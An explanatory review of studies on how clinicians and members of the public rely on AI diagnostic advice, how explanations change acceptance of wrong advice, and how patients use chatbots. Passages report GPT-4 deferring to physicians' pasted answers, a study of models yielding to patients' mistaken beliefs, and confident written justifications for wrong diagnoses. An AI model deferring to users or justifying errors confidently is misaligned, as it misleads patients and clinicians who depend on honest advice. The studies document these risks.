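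Clinicians accept far more advice in other settings. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They then accepted its answer in 395 of these and were right in 96% of those cases. When they rejected its answer, they were right only 32% of the time. They also changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones after seeing the AI's output, but over-reliance can explain at most 13 of these changes, because the AI had agreed with the original diagnosis in the other 33.

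Good advice may also go unused because nobody asks for it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the trial mentioned earlier, tested 50 physicians and found that a chatbot did not help them. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians scored 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, while the chatbot alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have rejected good answers, but others may never have asked the questions that would have produced them.

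### Who is more at risk

Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with advice they believed came from an AI. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. More experienced pathologists and dermatologists also relied less on AI in the studies described above.

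But clinicians who rely less on AI don't necessarily judge its advice better. In the ear study, professors accepted 66% of the recommendations they had first disagreed with, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. When the professors kept their first answer, they were right only 42% of the time. In the endoscopy study, the four experts gave up a right answer after wrong advice about as often as the 18 non-experts (28% and 29%). When their first answer was wrong, the experts accepted correct advice less often (28% against 38%).

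Specialists follow wrong advice too. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that many radiologists, as well as less specialised physicians, repeatedly followed wrong advice about chest X-rays in *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021). In the vignette paper's own pilot study, mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

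Pathologists who were more confident in their first estimates relied slightly less on the AI, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. The cause could run in either direction, because agreeing with an AI may itself make people more confident. Taking the AI away from the endoscopists lowered their confidence but not their accuracy, so a clinician's confidence when using AI is a poor sign that the answer is right.

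The evidence on workload also conflicts. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. A countdown on a screen also poorly simulates the pressure of a long shift with too many patients.

The best evidence on how case difficulty changes the effect of AI advice comes from *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026). Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o suggested diagnoses during the conversation. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation, and the right one was among them in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without. The assistant raised accuracy by 44 percentage points in the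 hardest quarter of cases but lowered it by 8 in the easiest quarter. The doctors who were least accurate without the assistant improved the most with it.

When doctors can solve an easy case alone, correct advice helps them little and wrong advice can lead them into error. However, the study probably exaggerates this pattern, because it defined difficulty by how often doctors failed without AI. Cases that they happened to get right would count as easy, leaving little room for AI to improve their results.

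### Do seeded errors exaggerate the problem?

One objection to these experiments is that the AI is wrong far too often. Qazi and colleagues put errors in half of one group's cases, and Dratsch and colleagues put them in 12 of 40 cases after ten correct suggestions. The objection is right about total harm, which depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose doctors alone are right in 80% of cases, and wrong advice would mislead them in 30% of those. If the AI is wrong for 500 of 1,000 patients, it will mislead doctors in 120 cases, but if it is wrong for 50, it will mislead them in 12.

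Both calculations use the same 30%, though, and automation complacency could even raise it when errors are rare. A doctor may be more likely to miss one error among 100 recommendations than one among two.

The available comparisons don't show that seeded errors are generally more persuasive than real ones. The dermatologists, whose wrong advice came from the researchers, gave up a right answer in 14% of the cases where it could have misled them. The rate was 29% for the endoscopists and 35% for the physicians in the CORA study, both of whom faced an AI's own errors. The tasks differ too much to show that real errors are more misleading, but real errors clearly can mislead.

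Cusacovich and colleagues also show that counting wrong answers that match the AI's can overstate its influence. Their assistant gave a wrong diagnosis in 98 consultations without seeded errors. Doctors who could see that diagnosis gave it first in 57% of cases, but doctors who couldn't see it did so in 40%, presumably because the symptoms misled both them and the AI. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the study is compatible with a large effect or none. The trial by Qazi and colleagues avoids overstating the AI's influence in this way by comparing randomly assigned groups on the same cases.

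Vignettes also leave out safeguards that exist in practice. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, cardiologists said that if an AI contradicted their judgement, they would most often order more tests, and many would seek a second opinion. These checks could catch mistakes that an experiment would count as final. But they depend on the doctor noticing a disagreement, and a doctor who sees the AI's answer first may never form a different opinion.

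## How the form and timing of an explanation change what people accept

Developers often add explanations to AI advice so that clinicians can catch its mistakes. Explanations have helped people do this in some experiments, but in others they have made wrong advice more persuasive. The effect depends largely on the form of the explanation and whether the reader can check it. Seeing the AI's answer before forming an opinion may also matter, though the evidence for that is weaker.

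### Five kinds of explanation

Suppose software suggests that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. It could support the suggestion in any of these ways:

| Form | How the software makes it | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Colours the parts of the image that most affected the score | Roughly where the model's evidence lay | What the model detected there |
| Similar past cases | Finds stored images that the model represents in a similar way | The image resembles known cases of pneumonia | Whether it resembles cases of other diseases just as much |
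| Ranked differential diagnosis | Lists possible diseases, likeliest first | Which diseases to consider | How likely each one is, and whether the right one is missing |
| Free-text reasons | Describes findings that fit the diagnosis | Which findings to look for | Whether those findings led to the diagnosis |
| Step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) | Writes out intermediate steps before the answer | An argument that a reader can check | Whether the model reached its answer that way |

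In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) distinguish between an explanation's correctness, faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is correct if its medical content is true, faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. A doctor can check whether an X-ray shows a shadow in the right lung, but usually can't tell from the explanation whether that shadow influenced the model's answer.

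### Heatmaps and a biased model

Grad-CAM, a widely used method, makes heatmaps from the inner workings of an image classifier. The classifier divides the image into a coarse grid and records how strongly each of many learned features appears in each square. Grad-CAM works out how much each feature raises the score for the diagnosis, then adds up the features in each square:

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

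Here Aₖ(i, j) is the strength of feature k in square (i, j), and αₖ is the average effect of that feature on the score. The classifier Kayser and colleagues used had a seven-by-seven grid, so each square covered about 2% of the X-ray. A bright square shows roughly where the evidence was, but not whether the model responded to infected lung or to the rib in front of it. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review, reports that some heatmaps change substantially after tiny changes to the image, and warns against treating heatmaps as proof that a model is reliable.

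Regulators had hoped that explanations would protect clinicians from flawed models. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The clinicians read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two vignettes without AI advice and six with it. In three of those six, the advice came from a deliberately biased model. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps explaining the advice.

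The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

| | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
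| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points, and the heatmaps recovered only about two of them. The confidence interval for this improvement is −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have lowered accuracy slightly further or prevented more than half of the loss. Even a 7.2-point improvement would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

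The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reported that most of the loss without heatmaps came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have. Jabbour told the outlet that the team had meant the heatmaps to be obviously wrong and expected participants to notice. But a clinician who sees highlighted collarbones has to work out that the model is responding to bone density, which reflects age, and is using age in place of signs of infection. Even a lung expert may not make those connections, or may assume that the software has found something subtle.

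Explanations, including heatmaps, had small effects on average accuracy in other studies. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, though this further increase could be due to chance. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found a clearer benefit from explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's. The average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations, although 20 of them did worse with explanations.

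### Text against heatmaps

Kayser and colleagues compared heatmaps with text explanations. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 20 X-rays with the AI's advice alone, 20 with a heatmap added, 20 with a text explanation added and 20 with both. The researchers told participants they were using four different AI models, but the same classifier produced all the advice, which was right 70% of the time. A model trained on sentences from real radiology reports wrote the text explanations.

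Across all cases, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between any two of the four versions. But when the advice was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both.

Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. This allowed Kayser and colleagues to separate four situations:

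| | More correct explanation | Less correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI's diagnosis right | Convincing | Confusing |
| AI's diagnosis wrong | Misleading | Revealing |

The "misleading" cases are the most troubling, because checking the explanation can make the error harder to catch. A text explanation might accurately describe a hazy patch in the lower lung but attribute it to bleeding when the cause is pneumonia. A doctor who looks for the patch will find it and may take that as confirmation of the diagnosis. In cases like these, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong diagnosis with a text explanation than without one.

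Combining text with a heatmap worked best when good explanations came with correct diagnoses and poor explanations with wrong ones. In those cases, people who saw text and a heatmap were 7.1 points more accurate than people who saw only text. But a hospital can't limit itself to those cases, and when the quality of the explanation didn't match that of the diagnosis, the combination seemed to make people less accurate than having no explanation.

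Participants liked text explanations best and heatmaps least, and on average believed that the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text. A hospital that asked its doctors to choose would probably have ended up with text, the version that left them most vulnerable to wrong advice.

### Step-by-step reasoning against a ranked list

Asking a language model to explain its diagnosis can change the diagnosis. Chain of thought began as a way to improve a model's answers. The text a model writes before its answer becomes part of the input for that answer, which in effect gives the model more room to compute. Lack and colleagues note that this text may not show how the model reached its conclusion. Many products also hide the text or display a summary written by a smaller model. Lack and colleagues argue that developers should stop offering such reasons to users, because people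 mistake them for evidence of understanding.

That argument counts strongly against treating the steps as a record of the model's thinking, but less strongly against using them as reasoning to check. If a model writes that a mass contains fat, and that this makes one kind of tumour likely, a radiologist can look for fat on the scan however the model reached its answer.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether radiologists benefit from such steps. In late 2025, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning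 that led to one diagnosis.

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's main diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) | Adherence when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

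Adherence is the share of cases in which the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's diagnosis or the first entry on its list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise errors, while the list encouraged them to accept errors. They suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop looking for diseases that aren't on it. Psychologists found a similar effect in the 1970s, when people who studied diagrams of possible faults failed to notice that some branches were missing.

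The adherence figures only partly support this conclusion. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning resisted the AI's errors far better than those who saw the list, but no better than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The list may therefore have made radiologists more likely to accept errors, and the reasoning may not have helped.

The errors also differed between formats, and some mistakes are harder to spot than others. GPT-4's main diagnosis was wrong in seven cases with the list and in four with step-by-step reasoning. The 80.0% includes radiologists who would have made the same mistake without AI.

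The larger problem is that GPT-4 was most accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. A radiologist who always copied its main diagnosis would have scored 80% with step-by-step reasoning, 75% with the diagnosis alone and 65% with the list. Step-by-step reasoning would therefore have led by 5 and 15 points even if no one had read the explanations. The observed leads were 7.2 and 9.7 points, so more accurate advice could account for most of the first and all of the second.

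Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. They first limited the analysis to cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally correct in every format. In these cases, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the diagnosis alone and 77.6% without AI. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared. But this check is weak because the percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and scores above 90% leave little room for one format to outperform another.

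Step-by-step reasoning also kept its advantage in a statistical model of all 20 cases that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a right answer were about 1.7 times those with the diagnosis alone. But this adjustment treats all wrong diagnoses as equally easy to catch, and they probably weren't.

The trial is good evidence that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it more useful to radiologists, but much weaker evidence that reading the reasoning helped them judge its advice. To test that, researchers would need to keep the diagnosis the same and change only the explanation, as Kayser and colleagues did.

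### Lay people and primary care physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, also kept the diagnosis separate from the explanation. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 lay people looked at photographs of 12 skin lesions and decided whether each was a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An image classifier gave the right diagnosis for ten and the wrong one for two. Participants saw its diagnosis and confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations:

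- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- three similar images from the training data with the same diagnosis
- reasons written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images

| Change in accuracy with AI (percentage points) | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
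| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with the diagnosis alone, they added 4.8 points to the benefit of right advice and 6.5 points to the harm from wrong advice. If people reacted the same way at other levels of AI accuracy, written reasons would improve average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 / 11.3), even though they make each AI error more dangerous.

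How Xu and colleagues produced the reasons helps explain the result. They gave GPT-4V the classifier's diagnosis and told it to explain that diagnosis to a lay person, listing only criteria it was certain of and adding nothing else. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. This fitted the melanoma checklist that participants had just learned, but harmless moles can be uneven too. Text written to justify a given answer, with no room for doubt, will sound much the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made the tone more confident.

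In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, without a list of options. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed with any of the explanations. Xu says in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts can test an explanation against what they know, while for less experienced users "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

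The physicians probably did resist wrong advice better than the lay people, but accuracy is a poor measure of that here. The physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it could not fall nearly as far as the lay people's, which started at 69.7%. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without any change in score.

Xu and colleagues addressed the difference in difficulty by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more. They also classed participants as "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and found more of them among the students. But participants could also meet this definition because they lacked skill. If all the images were equally hard, a physician with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI would still miss two images in a row 78% of the time (0.885²) and could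 count as deferential.

Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians performed best with the AI's prediction alone. They gained 25.8 points that way and 17.7 with written reasons, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. With written reasons, physicians' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right, while the confidence of lay people who received wrong advice became a worse one.

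### Seeing the AI's answer first or second

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Half of the groups made their own diagnosis before seeing it (human-first), and the others saw it with the image (AI-first). To give everyone two attempts, the researchers later hid the advice from the AI-first groups and asked them to reconsider.

Showing the AI's diagnosis first made no clear difference to final accuracy. The evidence that it encourages over-reliance comes mainly from the share of deferential participants. When the AI came first, that share was 8.4 percentage points higher among lay people, which could be chance, and 19 points higher among physicians who saw written reasons. The difference among physicians amounts to only three or four people, because the 153 physicians were spread over eight groups of about 19. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit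 to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This is a sensible precaution, but their data support it less firmly than the accounts from Columbia and MIT suggest.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found that seeing the AI's opinion first could even help. Seventy US physicians worked through vignettes with a version of GPT-4 set up to act as a colleague. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85%. Those who gave their own answer first scored 75% before seeing its opinion and 82% after. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance. On the parts of the test covering the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

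These results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues. GPT-4 alone scored higher than either group of physicians in this trial, so relying on it more would usually have raised their scores. The researchers did not insert errors to see what would happen when GPT-4 was wrong.

In the human-first version, physicians pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case, and the transcripts suggested that these answers influenced GPT-4 despite instructions to analyse the case independently first. A physician could then mistake GPT-4's agreement for an independent second opinion. Hospitals can avoid this by having the AI produce its answer before it receives the physician's.

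Forming an opinion first can protect doctors from wrong advice, but it can also make them slower to accept right advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. The *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* shows both effects with a newer model, GPT-5. Its suggestions rarely turned a clinician's right answer into a wrong one. Clinicians with its help included the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for those without it, but GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%.

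Whether to show the AI's answer before or after asking for the doctor's view therefore depends on which error matters more. If a tool is usually right about conditions that doctors tend to miss, showing its answer first may prevent more harm. Asking for the doctor's view first makes more sense when the AI's errors are dangerous and the doctor has a good chance of catching them.

### Why the results differ

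An explanation helps people tell right advice from wrong only if it looks different to them in the two cases. The same ratio that describes a medical test can express this:

P(explanation seems this convincing | advice right) / P(explanation seems this convincing | advice wrong)

If the ratio is 1, a convincing explanation doesn't indicate whether the advice is right, and people it persuades will accept more right and wrong advice alike. This seems to have happened in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, where written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI, and the increase did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. In the CORA study, people accepted both right and wrong advice more often when the citations seemed to support it.

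The ratio depends on the reader as well as the text. A dermatologist may see that a mole's uneven shape is within the normal range, while the patient sees only that the description is accurate. Medical expertise isn't always enough. The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues knew that collarbones don't show pneumonia, but they also needed to understand what a highlighted collarbone revealed about the model.

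The effect of an explanation also depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared verbal logic questions from a US law school admission test with visual puzzles that asked people to find the missing piece of an abstract pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, with the explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

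Reasons worked much better for the logic questions than for the visual puzzles. Eighty people received GPT-5's answers to questions chosen so that 60% of the answers were right. People who also saw GPT-5's reasons scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answers. They accepted more right answers (89.2% compared with 62.5%) and corrected more wrong ones (47.5% compared with 27.5%), but still failed to correct more than half of the errors. Each group had only 20 people, and the explanations for the visual puzzles came from other models, so the task may not be the only cause of the difference.

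A logic question contains everything a reader needs to check each step, as does some medical advice. If an AI recommends a dose and shows the patient's weight, the dose per kilogram and the multiplication, a pharmacist can check all three. If it tells a patient that a mole has an irregular border, the patient can confirm that the border is irregular but not that this makes the mole dangerous.

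## What patients take from chatbot advice

A patient who consults a chatbot has to describe the problem well enough to get useful advice, and then understand the reply correctly. Both steps often go wrong. In one large experiment, chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given all the facts, but people using the same chatbots did so only about a third of the time.

### Ten scenarios and three chatbots

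In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

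Participants then chose which service they needed: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right choice for each scenario. Participants were also asked to name all the medical conditions they considered relevant to their decision. Four other doctors had listed the plausible conditions, and an answer counted as correct if it included at least one of them.

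The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or any source they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group, the control, used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. All three chatbots are much older than the models in use in December 2026.

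### Where the right answer got lost

| Share that named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The drop from the first row to the second, of 18 to 32 percentage points, happened before participants had a relevant suggestion to read. The drop from the second row to the third, of at least 31 to 39 points, happened afterwards. The second drop was at least twice as large as the first with Command R+, but the two drops were closer in size with the other two chatbots.

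The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13) and was also more likely to name the most serious possibilities.

### What participants told the chatbot

To see why chatbots did worse in conversation, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of chatbot and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked, but nine did not. One person with the gallstones scenario never described where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor would normally ask about all three, but a patient may not know they matter. This problem mostly doesn't arise with AI-written discharge letters, because the facts come from the hospital's record.

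How participants phrased their questions also limited what they learned. Several asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invite an answer about stress instead of a list of possible causes. Others may have asked only what to do, which a chatbot can answer sensibly without naming a condition. The chatbots working alone were asked directly to name conditions. They may also have given longer lists than the participants, who named 1.33 conditions on average, and a longer list is more likely to include a right answer. Some of the gap may therefore come from the task and the scoring.

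The chatbots also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, the chatbot started with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that was not central to the scenario. In one conversation, a chatbot gave a British participant part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

It isn't always clear whether the participant or the chatbot was responsible for bad advice. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the participant sent to emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning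 sign. The other participant left out this crucial fact, but the symptoms they did report were worrying enough to make the advice to lie down unsafe.

### What participants took from the replies

The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. In participants' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions listed were correct. Participants therefore chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. When a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, the participant named one in the final answer at most about half the time.

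Not all of these omissions were misreadings. Suppose a chatbot suggests tension headache, migraine and meningitis, and the participant writes down only "migraine". The participant may have thought the chatbot had ruled out meningitis, or may have understood the reply and judged migraine the best fit. Both would get the same score, so a researcher would have to ask the participant what the chatbot had said about meningitis to tell them apart.

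Two participants seemed to judge the chatbot as they would a person, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another withheld a symptom and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions. A participant given a scenario about kidney stone pain redirected the conversation after Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms. Lay users can therefore catch some errors, but 30 transcripts are too few to show how often they do.

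Users' satisfaction was a poor indicator of how well they had done. People who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had done worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing a service.

### Choosing where to go for care

For a real patient, going to the right service usually matters more than naming the condition. The chatbots were much weaker at choosing the service than at naming the condition. Working alone, GPT-4o chose the right service in 64.7% of cases, Command R+ in 55.5% and Llama 3 in 48.8%. Participants using the chatbots chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group. People in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

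Even someone who gave the chatbot every fact and followed its recommendation exactly would, on average, have chosen the wrong service 44% of the time, so better communication alone would not have solved the problem. For Llama 3, the difference in accuracy between the chatbot alone and its users could be due to chance.

Real patients might get different results. They can feel their own symptoms instead of reading about them, and they have more reason to read the chatbot's reply carefully. But they may also be frightened or in pain. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they recommend more realistic tests only after chatbots succeed in these scenarios.

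### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test medical chatbots on questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The chatbots usually passed, but in several cases a chatbot scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users answered the matching scenario correctly.

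Medical exam questions list the important findings, usually in medical language, along with a set of possible answers. They test whether a model can connect the findings to a diagnosis, but not whether a patient would have mentioned those findings or would understand the reply.

Simulated patients seem more realistic because they hold a conversation. The researchers repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. They gave it a scenario and told it to use plain language, not invent symptoms, and act as if it had no medical knowledge. In a total of 300 conversations, it consulted each of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions as the human participants.

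| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using chatbots | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real participants using chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The simulation reproduced a little over half of the drop in naming conditions, but none of the drop in choosing a service. It also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. For choosing a service, a 10-point difference between scenarios in simulated patients' scores corresponded to a difference of only 2 to 3.3 points among real people, depending on the chatbot. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real scores. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios.

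The simulated patients also behaved much more alike than real people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or all ten chose the wrong one. One likely reason is that the same model played every patient. A model told to act as if it had no medical knowledge still has that knowledge, so it may mention the symptom that matters and recognise the most important line in the chatbot's reply.

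Researchers still use simulated patients to test current models. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests whether nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, give in to patients' mistaken beliefs. A single model plays the patient throughout, so differences between the nine can't come from differences between patients. Developers can also run thousands of simulations, which helps them find dangerous advice before anyone receives it.

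A high score in simulation doesn't show that people will get good results. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) reports that a system for advising patients followed medical flowcharts with 99.10% accuracy across 37,200 simulated conversations. Llama 3 scored similarly, at 99.2%, when it was tested alone before real people used it.

Bean and colleagues recommend testing medical chatbots with real users before releasing them to the public. Such a test is most useful if it records what the user said, what the chatbot recommended and what the user then decided. A developer can't tell from the final decision alone whether the chatbot needs to ask better questions or write clearer answers.

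### Rating answers without knowing who wrote them

People in the scenario experiment often failed to use good suggestions. Another study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), tested whether people can recognise doubtful ones. The researchers collected 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer them. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, and the researchers classed 56% as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy.

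About 300 people took part in three experiments, with roughly 100 in each. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, no better than chance. In the second, 96 people rated answers without being told who had written them:

| | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
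| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Willingness to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. They also said they would be nearly as willing to follow low-accuracy AI answers as high-accuracy ones, and the differences in willingness between these two types and doctors' answers could be due to chance. Lay people judging skin lesions had similar trouble when an AI gave written reasons for a wrong diagnosis.

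The third experiment added labels attributing the answers to a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. People trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when the label was "doctor", but this label did not have the same effect on low-accuracy answers.

The title's claim that people "over trust" AI is stronger than the evidence. An answer counted as "low accuracy" even if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so the label did not always mean the answer was wrong. The physicians also seem to have known that an AI had written the answers, and the study found that physicians rated AI answers lower when they knew the source. When six other physicians rated the answers without knowing who had written them, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Lay people who rated the two about equally were therefore not clearly mistaken.

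The ratings are better evidence that lay people struggle to tell more accurate AI answers from less accurate ones. But participants imagined someone else's problem, read single answers with no chance to ask questions, and only rated their own understanding. Shekar and colleagues argue that the findings should extend to newer models because these can also produce convincing mistakes, but the study did not test any newer models.

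People's reports of what they do are more mixed. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 had followed a chatbot's advice, and only 12 had checked it elsewhere. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites.

### Newer models and health chatbots

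Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, written by an author of the scenario experiment, addresses the objection that the chatbots were out of date. It notes that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. There is now direct evidence for some of these problems.

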